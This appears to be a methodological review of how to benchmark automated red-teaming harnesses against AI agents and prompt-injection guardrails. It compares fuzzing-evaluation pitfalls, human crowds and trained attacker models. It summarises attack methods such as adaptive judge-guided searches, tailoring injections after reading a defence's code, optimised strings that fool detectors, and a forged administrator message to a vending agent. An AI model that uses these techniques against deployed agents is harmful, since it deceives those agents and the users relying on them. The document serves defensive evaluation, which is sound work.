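The extra factor depends on the requests that are hardest to break. If some are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero, and attackers make slow progress because those requests rarely break. If even the hardest request has, say, a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt, μ is about 0.01, and the share still unbroken eventually shrinks exponentially. In the paper's experiments, the small Llama-3.2-3B showed this faster decline under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the power law.

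When the target is an agent, a third possibility is that some scenarios can't be broken because the agent lacks the necessary tool. The invented figures below give the share of scenarios still unbroken in each case.

| Attempts per scenario | Power law (C = 1, a = 0.3) | The same, with μ = 0.01 | 40% impossible, the rest broken in 17% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 45% | 49% |
| 100 | 25% | 9% | 40% |
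| 1,000 | 13% | below 0.001% | 40% |

A test with 50 scenarios could not tell these three cases apart after ten attempts. After 1,000 attempts, one target's defenses are slowly failing, another's have failed completely, and the third target is as safe as it will ever be.

All of these formulas assume independent attempts, so a harness that learns from earlier attempts can break more scenarios than they predict. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it broke 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within 320. If each scenario had a fixed chance of breaking per query, the second 150 queries would be expected to break at most 13% of the remaining 87 scenarios, because the easier ones had already been broken. A forecast made on that basis after the first 150 queries would have put the total at 320 queries at no more than about 26. Chance may explain part of the difference, but attackers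 that share notes and build on their best attempts would produce the same pattern. If a real attacker could make 1,000 attempts, the developer should run the full 1,000 on at least a few scenarios instead of relying on a curve.

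## How fuzzing benchmarks went wrong, and whether red-teaming benchmarks repeat it

A developer choosing between two attack harnesses will probably run both on the same agent and keep the one that breaks more scenarios. Fuzzing researchers have long compared fuzzers this way, and audits of their work show how easily such comparisons go wrong. Klees and colleagues read 32 fuzzing papers and found that every evaluation lacked something important. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) collected 289 papers from leading conferences, studied a random 150, and tried to reproduce eight of them. They could not fully reproduce the claims of any of the eight. But they had chosen those eight from papers whose evaluations had already caught their attention, so the 150 are a better guide to ordinary practice.

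### Results that depend on luck

A fuzzer makes random choices, so two runs on the same program can end very differently. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and its variant AFLFast 30 times each on the program `nm`. The median AFLFast run found nearly three times as many crashes as the median AFL run. Yet one AFL run found about 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run only about 800, so comparing just those two would have favored the wrong fuzzer. Of the 32 papers they reviewed, 17 didn't state the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues infer that each used only one.

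They recommended 30 runs and a statistical test. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) reports that none of the studies it lists used 30 runs. Schloegel and colleagues read 150 papers and found that 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment and 63% used no statistical test.

The usual test for comparing two fuzzers is the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the runs by result and gives the probability of a ranking at least this lopsided if the fuzzers were equally good. With three runs each, there are 20 possible rankings, and in two of them every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other. Even that result has a 10% probability by luck, so the test can never reach the customary 5% threshold. With five runs each, the probability of such a complete separation is 2 in 252, or 0.8%.

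A statistical test can show that a difference between two fuzzers is real, but not how large it is. To measure the size, Klees and colleagues point to a statistic called Â12, the chance that a run of fuzzer A beats a run of fuzzer B, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if the two are equally good and 1 if A always wins.

Even 20 runs may not be enough to rank fuzzers that perform similarly. Google's free service FuzzBench runs every fuzzer under the same conditions, normally 20 times per program. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues found nine FuzzBench experiments from spring 2021 that had tested identical versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs. The ranking by median code coverage was the same in all nine experiments for only one program. In one case, a fuzzer ranked second in one experiment and ninth in another.

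Rankings exaggerate this instability because a tiny difference in coverage can move a fuzzer a full place. On the download tool `curl`, the fuzzer Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May and lost to it four days later, though their average coverage over all the experiments was nearly the same, at 17,965 for Honggfuzz and 17,960 for AFL++.

Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the number of runs that each fuzzer needs:

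n ≈ 1.80 / [Φ(P / (√2·CV)) − ½]²

P is the improvement as a percentage of the baseline, and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the probability that a run of the better fuzzer beats a run of the baseline, which Â12 estimates. The constant 1.80 sets the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real difference at 5% each. With a CV of 5%, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 10 runs, a 5% improvement 27, and a 1% improvement about 570.

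### How much attackers vary

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured the same kind of variation in language models. Four models each made 100 attempts to break into a server with three deliberately vulnerable services. The server's setup, the instructions and the control program stayed the same, but the target had no guardrail and the models are no longer current. The table shows how many of each model's 100 runs compromised a given number of services.

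| Attacker | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

Gemini was clearly more reliable than GPT-4o-mini. But if a tester had run each model once, Gemini would have come out ahead only 38% of the time, tied 50% of the time and lost 12% of the time, which makes Â12 about 0.63. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model and target. Thirty runs would detect a large difference, such as 50% against 19%, about four times in five, but would not detect a moderate one that reliably.

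When a harness learns from its attempts, the whole search counts as one run, because an early lucky success can affect every later attempt. The email agent's developer made 1,000 attempts, but if each one built on the last, they amount to one run.

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, show how misleading a single search can be. They used Go-Explore to attack an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Go-Explore, an algorithm first used on games, keeps an archive of situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. One version judged whether a situation was new using only the names of the tools the agent had used, and the other used the full record. Each version ran with five random-number seeds, which set the starting point for the program's random choices. The table shows the number of findings, which are episodes that set off a security detector.

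| Random-number seed | Tool names only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The full record looks more than twice as good on average, but all of the difference comes from random-number seed 42. Across the other four seeds, each version has seven findings in total. Detecting a doubling would take about 16 runs of each version by Zhang and colleagues' formula, which is only approximate for such small counts.

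Bhatt and colleagues conclude that single-seed comparisons are unreliable, yet most of their other experiments use only seed 42. In one of these, the number of findings fell from 16 to 1 when bonus points were added for promising behaviour. The 16 is the outlier in the table, so this is weak evidence that the bonuses do harm.

Fixing the random-number seed doesn't make a search repeatable either. Fuzzers like AFL favour inputs that run quickly, so small differences in timing change which input comes next, and the runs diverge. Providers of hosted language models may not guarantee identical answers to the same prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Erdem cites, answers can vary even at a temperature of zero.

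### Unequal conditions

The time limit can determine which fuzzer wins. When Klees and colleagues started from three sample files, AFLFast led AFL on `nm` after six hours, with a median of four crashes to none. After 24 hours, AFL led by 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so repeating the six-hour runs would not have revealed the reversal. Klees and colleagues recommend running for at least 24 hours and plotting results over time. The ranking of attacks on language models can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a simple random attack overtook a more elaborate one by the fifteenth try.

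Fuzzers being compared also need equal computing resources and the same seeds. Schloegel and colleagues found eight papers that gave one fuzzer more computing resources than another. In four of them, the new fuzzer had preparation time that didn't count towards its limit. Eight papers used different seeds for different fuzzers, though in three of those the fuzzers' designs made it necessary. In red teaming, the comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG was even more uneven, because Generation Exploitation had 392 answers per request in which to find a success and GCG had one.

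Model settings can create the same problem without anyone noticing. Erdem meant to run all four models at a temperature of 0.3, but a missing line in the program left Claude at 1.0. The program also kept Qwen's full conversation but cut the other models' history to the opening instructions and the ten most recent messages. In 57% of runs, Qwen took passwords it had found on one service and tried them on another. Claude and Gemini never did, but they may have lost the passwords when their history was cut.

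A measuring tool can also favour one of the systems being compared. The evaluation of the fuzzer FishFuzz measured coverage on a version of the program with extra code that only FishFuzz had received feedback about. On `cxxfilt`, FishFuzz appeared to cover 8.44% more than AFL++. When Schloegel and colleagues used a standard version, the lead fell to 1.69%. A red-teaming harness gains a similar advantage if the judge that guides its search also produces the final score, because only that harness can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

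Comparisons also need a strong baseline. The developers of FuzzJIT reported that it achieved 16% to 33% more coverage than the established fuzzer Fuzzilli. Schloegel and colleagues measured 2% to 12% less, and suspect that the original comparison used an outdated Fuzzilli. Bhatt and colleagues compared Go-Explore with manual red teaming and random fuzzing, but took typical figures for those two methods from the literature instead of running them. Those figures come from other targets and budgets, so they can't show which method is better.

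A good baseline can also show which part of a new tool helps. The fuzzer DARWIN uses an evolutionary method to choose how to alter its inputs. Schloegel and colleagues replaced only that method with random choice and found no significant difference in coverage. In a similar test of GPTFUZZER, picking seeds at random made its best template much less successful, which suggests that its seed selection helps.

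### Counting one weakness many times

People use fuzzers to find bugs, but many papers count crashes and try to remove the duplicates automatically. Klees and colleagues checked how well this works on `cxxfilt`. They built 812 later versions of the program and ran every crashing input on each one. If an input stopped crashing the program after a particular repair, they assigned it to the bug that repair fixed. AFL's deduplication rule had classified about 57,000 crashes as unique, but nearly all came from nine bugs.

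Counting "unique" crashes instead of actual bugs also affected the comparison between fuzzers. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a statistically significant difference, but its lead in actual bugs was small and fell just short of significance.

Another common method, stack hashing, groups crashes by the last few functions the program called. It reduced the total to 595 groups, still far more than the nine bugs. About 16% of the groups also mixed crashes from different bugs. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both landed in groups with other bugs' crashes. A tester who kept one crash from each group could have thrown away the only evidence of that bug.

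Official vulnerability reports aren't a reliable measure either. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 entries that 35 papers claimed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Maintainers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%, and 11% were invalid. The remaining 26% were still hidden from the public, so some of those may be genuine. In one case, six entries described the same bug, which the program's maintainers never acknowledged.

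Bhatt and colleagues found a similar gap between reports and real attacks. They counted an attack as verified only if an injection appeared in outside content, a dangerous action followed immediately, and the action succeeded. By that standard, 70% to 90% of findings were false alarms. The standard may miss an agent that acts on an injection several steps later, but a few such cases would hardly change that share.

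| Version of the harness | Findings | Verified attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus points only | 18 | 0 |
| Targeted prompts only | 13 | 1 |
| Three agents with different strategies | 16 | 2 |
| Three simple agents, same random-number seed | 7 | 3 |
| One enhanced agent | 26 | 5 |

Ranking these versions by findings puts the one with no verified attacks second. Each version was run only once, so ranking them by verified attacks isn't reliable either.

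Verified attacks can still be duplicates. When Bhatt and colleagues increased the number of agents to 100 in a larger experiment without a guardrail, the agents found 54 attacks, but these fell into the same four types that 20 agents had already found. The types describe the harmful action, such as writing a file or running a command, so each could include several weaknesses.

Klees and colleagues' method of grouping crashes by repair is harder to apply to a guardrail. A single rule against sending attachments to new addresses may stop all 40 successful attacks on the email agent. The method would then count them as one weakness, even if the classifier misses them for three different reasons. Retraining the classifier may also stop attacks that have nothing in common with the new training examples. The developer can still group attacks by technique and by the check they got past, and should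 report the number of groups alongside the number of successes.

### Planted bugs and real ones

With a ground-truth benchmark, testers know the weaknesses in advance, so they can count misses and recognise duplicates. LAVA does this for fuzzing by inserting artificial bugs into real programs. Each bug produces a telltale sign, such as a particular error message, just before the program crashes, so the tester knows which bug the fuzzer has found. In 2018, Klees and colleagues recommended such benchmarks over counting "unique" crashes.

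By 2024 that advice had changed. Schloegel and colleagues report that researchers now consider LAVA-M, the version in common use, flawed because its bugs are easy for fuzzers to find and don't correspond to real ones. A fuzzer that finds every planted bug may therefore do much worse on real software, and the fuzzer that scores highest on LAVA-M may not be the best one to use. Still, 26 of the 150 papers used LAVA-M, some of them only for comparison with older work.

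Magma instead uses real vulnerabilities, putting a program's past bugs back into a recent version. This removes most of the objection, but somebody has already found every bug in Magma, and those bugs may be easier to find than undiscovered ones. Only six of the 150 papers used Magma, and 91 used no benchmark.

Planting weaknesses in copies of a guardrail, for instance by switching off one check, is the red-teaming version of LAVA, and the same objection applies. Switching off a check leaves a wide gap that many attacks get through, while a real gap may let through only attacks with a particular combination of language, wording and file type. A harness that finds every planted weakness may therefore still miss most real ones, though one that misses the planted weaknesses is clearly inadequate.

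The developer can get closer to Magma by keeping old versions of the guardrail, each with at least one known real weakness, and the attacks that led to each repair. The developer must keep those attacks out of the harness's seeds and its attacker's training data, or the harness may only repeat them. A new attack counts as finding the known weakness if it succeeds on the old version but fails after the repair, although a broad repair can stop unrelated attacks too.

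### A benchmark for red-teaming services

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares services that attack agents, whereas most agent-security benchmarks compare the agents themselves. It tested Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam on ten open-source agent applications, including an email assistant, an online shop and a trading agent. Other developers had built these independently of the benchmark, so an attack had to get through the applications' ordinary interfaces and permissions. The agents ran on small models, GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

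Each of the 46 scenarios has its own program to check the outcome. In one shop scenario, the program searches outgoing email for the customer's actual data. An agent's statement that it has sent the data doesn't count, and neither does the service's own verdict. Zhou and colleagues restored each application to a saved state before every attempt, so one attack could not affect the next. A service could send an agent up to ten messages directly, or plant one text for it to read. Every service tried every scenario three times.

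| Service | Successful runs (of 138) | Scenarios broken at least once (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 12 |
| All four together | – | 18 |

Some of these successes are partial. In a scenario with a coding agent, each successful run disclosed only one of four credentials. PyRIT achieved the full goal in 29 of its 35 successful runs and Promptfoo in 25.

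The table doesn't show which service is best. PyRIT broke the same 12 scenarios as DeepTeam and three more. If the two were equally good and there were three scenarios that only one of them broke, the same service would have broken all three a quarter of the time. When Zhou and colleagues scored partial successes by how much of the goal they achieved, PyRIT beat Dreadnode in two repetitions and lost in the third. With only three repetitions per service, the Mann-Whitney test would not have found a significant difference even if every repetition of one service had outscored every repetition of the other.

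It is also unclear how much the services complement each other. All four broke the same 12 scenarios. Four other scenarios were each broken by only one service, in only one run, so which service succeeded could be due to chance. The overlap may be because all the attacker models were GPT models.

Twenty-eight scenarios survived every attempt, including all 14 that involved the banking assistant, the smart home or the assistant for managing Kubernetes servers. The results can't show whether those agents were secure or the services missed their weaknesses. The 18 broken scenarios have known weaknesses, and each service found between 67% and 83% of them in three tries. That range overstates how well the services detect weaknesses, because the total leaves out any weakness that all four missed.

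One failed banking attack that Zhou and colleagues describe nearly succeeded. The assistant chose the attacker as the payee and then asked the user to confirm the payment. The test program sent no reply, so no money moved and the run correctly counted as a failure under the benchmark's rule. A hurried user, however, might have confirmed the payment. A developer who recorded only the final outcome would not know that the assistant had accepted the attacker as payee.

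Zhou and colleagues recorded the services' own verdicts but don't report how often those verdicts were wrong. Until someone publishes the error rates, a developer who uses such a service should check the successes it reports, and at least a sample of the failures it reports, against what happened in the application.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The table matches the main flaws in fuzzing research with their red-teaming equivalents.

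| Fuzzing flaw | Red-teaming equivalent | Evidence that it occurs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | One search stands for a harness's usual performance | 0 to 16 findings from one method, depending on the random-number seed | Repeat the whole search; report a test and an effect size |
| Unequal time, computing or seeds | Unequal attempts or model settings | 392 answers against one; temperatures of 1.0 and 0.3 | Match budgets and settings; plot success against attempts |
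| Weak or outdated baseline | Rival methods that nobody ran | Typical figures from the literature in place of measurements | Run and tune current rivals; replace one part at a time |
| Crashes counted as bugs | Successes counted as weaknesses | 54 attacks of only four types | Group successes by technique and by the check they passed |
| Invalid vulnerability reports | False alarms counted as findings | 70% to 90% of findings in one study | Check the effect in the environment |
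| Planted bugs that are too easy | Planted gaps unlike real ones | Plausible, but not yet measured | Restore old guardrails with known failures |

Fuzzing researchers can keep the exact version of a program and test it again years later, but many agents depend on a hosted model that its provider can change without notice. If a developer tests one harness in March and another in May, a difference in results may come from a change in the model. Alternating the two harnesses on the same days largely avoids this problem. Repeating a small fixed set of attacks at regular intervals can also reveal when the target has changed.

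A provider can affect the results without changing the model. During Erdem's test, Anthropic's servers were overloaded, and 91 of Claude's 1,135 calls returned an error. These errors cut short 39 of the 100 runs, and the success rate for one of the three services fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. An early draft of the paper treated the errors as safety refusals and reported that Claude refused 42% of the time, but Erdem found no refusals in the logs. In a guardrail test, the same mistake would make an outage look like resistance to attack. Zhou and colleagues avoided it by leaving invalid and incomplete attempts out of their results.

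Repeating experiments can take much less time in red teaming than in fuzzing. Zhang and colleagues calculate that comparing five fuzzers on 23 programs, with 20 day-long runs each, takes 55,200 processor hours. A PyRIT run in GreyZone took two minutes on average and cost at most about two cents in attacker tokens. Running all 46 scenarios 30 times, one run after another, would take about 46 hours and cost less than $30, not counting the cost of running the agents. Stronger attacker models and longer searches would cost considerably more.

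## Automated harnesses compared with human and stronger-model attackers

The email agent's developer can use a fair benchmark to learn which of two harnesses is better, but not whether either would find the attacks a determined person would. Comparisons of people and programs on the same targets have produced results that seem to conflict. In a 2025 experiment, a crowd of people broke all 29 shared scenarios, while an automated search broke 69%. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for people. Both results depend heavily on who counted as the attacker and what help they had.

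### Twelve defences, a search program and a crowd

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, presented at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved ASRs above 90% against most of the twelve.

An automated harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker model searched for injections that would get past the defences meant for agents. A second model scored each injection out of ten, so that the search could build on injections that nearly worked. If the defence was a classifier, the search also received the classifier's confidence score. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

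The table gives the share of 80 AgentDojo scenarios that were broken. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard template. Of the defences in the table, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text, and the other three are classifiers. He and colleagues also tested Spotlighting, MELON and the classifier PIGuard.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
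|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini with every guardrail and also with no defence. A developer who tested any of these guardrails with that model and attack would have reported a perfect result that the guardrail did not cause.

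Some defences still helped against the search. PIGuard lowered the ASR by 29 points on Gemini and 26 on GPT-5 Mini, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it on. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting's 28-point drop on GPT-5 Mini is evidence against it. However, they ran the search only once per scenario and say that its results vary a lot between runs.

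Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined a model, an ordinary task and a harmful goal, and some added a defence. Participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned at once whether they had succeeded. They didn't know which model they faced or that it might have a defence. The researchers report at least one success on every challenge, though the success rate per submission on the hardest ones rounds to 0.0%.

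The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model. The contestants together broke all 29. Three people tried every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, which broke 69%. The other two did worse than the search. The organisers chose only one task and one harmful goal for each defence, so the 29 scenarios cover few different situations.

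The contest's success rates per submission are much less informative. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. The scoring is a more likely cause of this difference than PromptGuard itself, because a classifier that can only block text doesn't make an agent easier to fool. Participants earned more points for shorter injections, and the shortest on each challenge won $200, so anyone who had found a working injection had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it.

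### What knowledge of the defence adds

An attacker who knows how a guardrail works can target its weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues tested this on MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task hidden and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Their search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B without information about MELON. Once the attacker model had MELON's paper and code, it wrote injections that had different effects in the two runs, and the attack success rate rose to 95%.

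*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker full access to the internals of both the agent and the defence. The attack program added an optimised string of characters to each injection. When the defence was a detector, the program chose strings that made the agent follow the injection and the detector classify the text as harmless. The paper tested eight defences on 100 cases, with agents built on two small models, and the attack success rate exceeded 50% against every defence.

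The original injections, with no string added and no defence in place, had succeeded in 56% of cases against the agent built on Vicuna-7B and in 9% against the one built on Llama 3 8B. Protect AI's classifier, one of the detectors, flagged 61% of the original injections. With the strings added, it flagged 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

Both models were old and weak even in 2025, and an attacker can't inspect the internals of a hosted model like Claude. But anyone can download an open guardrail and practise attacking it in private. A developer who protects the email agent with an open guardrail should therefore test that guardrail against an attacker who has a copy.

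Attackers can also learn a lot from source code alone. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences: Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. They worked out the defences' hidden prompts and assumptions, then wrote ordinary-language injections tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. The developer of the email agent already has the guardrail's code, so letting the attacking model read it is one of the easiest ways to strengthen a harness.

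### GPT-Red and the human attacks

OpenAI's comparison used scenarios from a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. In their announcement of GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues state that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red on different scenarios and goals.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a contest in which 464 people competed over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios the agent also had to hide the harmful action from the user, which makes success harder than in Nasr and colleagues' contest. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the effort. GPT-5.1 was added only for the last wave and received fewer attempts than any other model.

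Human attackers as a group probably broke well over 13% of the scenarios on GPT-5.1. Gray Swan's published benchmark includes 109 successful human attacks on that model, with no more than nine from any one scenario, so they must come from at least 13 of the contest's 41 scenarios (32%). The 13% figure could be right only if OpenAI's copy of the contest left out most of those scenarios.

The 13% is more likely an average over individual attacks. In their paper on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues use the term "average ASR" (attack success rate) and describe replacing each attack in a dataset of human attacks with a new one written by GPT-Red. If the human figure comes from replaying Gray Swan's whole benchmark on GPT-5.1, about 96% of those attacks were written for other models. But GPT-Red could try its drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting one.

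GPT-5.5, which has no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did considerably better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red's advantage over the human attackers therefore comes partly from practising on the target and partly from its training.

GPT-Red's training helps. When both models could query the target, GPT-Red had a higher attack success rate than GPT-5.5 for the same number of queries. It also tended to make more queries. This comparison is fairer than the one with people because both attackers used the same tools on the same target.

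Neither the human attackers nor GPT-Red faced a guardrail. Gray Swan asked providers to switch theirs off, and OpenAI's copy of the contest had no safeguards outside the model. The 84% figure therefore measures how easily GPT-5.1 could be misled, and GPT-Red might do much worse if a classifier screened its injections first.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an Andon Labs AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. Its message included false data to make it look like it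 came from an administrator.

This is good evidence that attacks found in simulation can work on a live product, which supports the use of mock mailboxes and similar test environments. However, it covers only one agent, and no person attempted the same goals for comparison. An outside attacker would also rarely have such a faithful simulation.

Wallace and colleagues don't claim that GPT-Red is generally better than people, and they note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not. GPT-Red has also had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks. OpenAI still uses human red teamers alongside it.

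### People who chose their own method

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated attacks by users of a hacking-challenge website run by their company, Dreadnode. Thirty of the site's challenges involve language models. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts. The researchers counted each user's work on one challenge as a case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they used any automation and 47.6% of those in which they used none.

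The gap may partly reflect who chose to automate, since users decided for themselves whether to write a program. Only about 5% of cases involved automation, and the people behind them were probably more skilled and more committed than average. Manual failures also included visitors who tried three prompts and left. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved anything.

The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation makes this worse. They had no direct record of which sessions were automated, so they inferred it from behaviour. They started with rules that labelled any session of more than 1,000 requests automated and any session of ten or fewer manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models in later stages. Persistence therefore affected which group a case fell into, and it also makes success more likely.

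Cases that mixed manual and automated work had a success rate of 63.1%, lower than the 76.9% for automation alone. The mixed cases may well have been harder, since people might start by hand and write a program only when a challenge turns out to be hard, so the gap doesn't show that human involvement hurts. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, manual users who succeeded did so about five times faster than automated ones.

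### Why the results disagree

Pooling probably explains much of the conflict between the studies. A crowd gets credit for a scenario if any member breaks it. If 200 people each have an independent 2% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of them succeeds 98% of the time, although a typical participant almost always fails. In Gray Swan's contest, only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet people broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues pooled their participants' results, which makes people look very strong, while OpenAI apparently averaged human attacks, which makes them look weak.

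The search was at a disadvantage because it ran once per scenario, while up to several hundred people attacked independently. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved its result. Making each run longer might not have helped much, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

Knowledge of the defence can't explain why the crowd beat the search, because the participants didn't know a defence was present, while the search could see a classifier's confidence score. Feedback is also a weaker explanation here, since both sides could see how the agent responded. Feedback matters much more in OpenAI's comparison, where access to the target was enough to lift GPT-5.5 above the human baseline.

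These studies differ too much in attackers' time and pay to show which kind of attacker is cheaper. The prize money in Nasr and colleagues' contest averaged less than $40 per participant. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, but every later test can reuse the trained attacker. A small company can't train such an attacker, though it may be able to pay an expert for a week.

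The search already succeeded almost every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B with most defences, so people could hardly improve on it there. The crowd's lead must come largely from harder combinations, such as those with the GPT-5 models or PIGuard. A developer testing an easy target would learn little from adding people.

| Comparison | Same target and scenarios? | Same attempts and information? | What it supports |
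|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and search (Nasr and colleagues) | Yes | No: many people against one run | One run misses weaknesses that a crowd finds |
| Best individual and search (Nasr and colleagues) | Yes | No: effort varied between scenarios | They were about equally good |
| Search with and without MELON's code | Yes | Yes, apart from the code | Knowing the defence helps |
| GPT-Red and people (Wallace and colleagues) | Rebuilt scenarios | No: only GPT-Red clearly practised on the target | GPT-Red with access beats an average human attack |
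| GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, both with queries | Yes | Yes, at equal numbers of queries | Training an attacker helps |
| Automated and manual users (Mulla and colleagues) | Same challenges | No: users chose their method and effort | Users who automate succeed more often |

Only the comparisons between programs are close to like for like. The attackers also come from different years. Nasr and colleagues' search used a 2025 model that wasn't trained as an attacker, so its 69% result is weak evidence of how GPT-Red would do on the same scenarios. None of these studies tested a trained attacker and a paid crowd against the same guardrail, so they can't be used to test the forecast by Panfilov and colleagues that people will become less effective as models improve.

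A developer can use both automated and human attackers. *Render Before Reading* describes a defence that turns all outside text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. The researchers attacked it with a program trained by reinforcement learning, a language model that rewrites whole injections, and seven paid experts, who worked for 144 hours in total and cost about $20,000. The researchers then tested six models against every attack that any of these attackers had found, with the defence on and off.

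| Target | Fixed templates, text | Fixed templates, image | All attackers pooled, text | All attackers pooled, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |

The pooled figures cover only AgentDojo's banking tasks, so they aren't exactly comparable with those for fixed templates. Even so, Haiku 4.5 looks almost invulnerable to the fixed templates and almost defenceless against the pooled attacks. The fixed templates also understate the defence's benefit, which the stronger attacks revealed, because they left it almost nothing to stop on Haiku.

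### What people find and what programs do with it

GPT-Red worked on scenarios that someone had already devised, each with a goal and a place to put the text. For the email agent, a person might notice that calendar invitations also reach the model, or that an attacker could gain more by hiding an invoice than by stealing one. More attempts on the original 50 scenarios would not reveal either problem. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a review of the instructions that red teamers receive, draws a similar distinction between people, who can use judgement to turn context into an attack strategy, and automated agents, which need a detailed description of the method but can work through any interface.

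Human attackers also find attacks that work across many scenarios and models. Gray Swan's researchers looked for groups of nearly identical injections that succeeded in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 of its injections came from one participant. Three of the other four groups also came from one participant each. The organisers couldn't have known in advance who would find such a template, which is a good reason to invite many people.

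Human attacks that work on strong models are particularly useful for testing other models. The 44 benchmark attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who has only a few days of expert time should therefore use them on the hardest target available.

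Programs can then build on these discoveries. *IterInject* (2026) takes its seeds from 27 strategies that Gray Swan's researchers identified in the contest, then refines them with a language model. *Gandalf the Red* provides 279,000 human attacks collected through an online game. People and programs sometimes discover the same attack independently. For example, an early version of GPT-Red also discovered injections that imitate the target model's own reasoning, which had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies.

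Automation is better for repeated work, such as retesting the guardrail after every change. A crowd can't repeat a contest under the same conditions, because returning members remember what worked and new people join. A program can also generate enough attacks to train on, which would cost too much with people.

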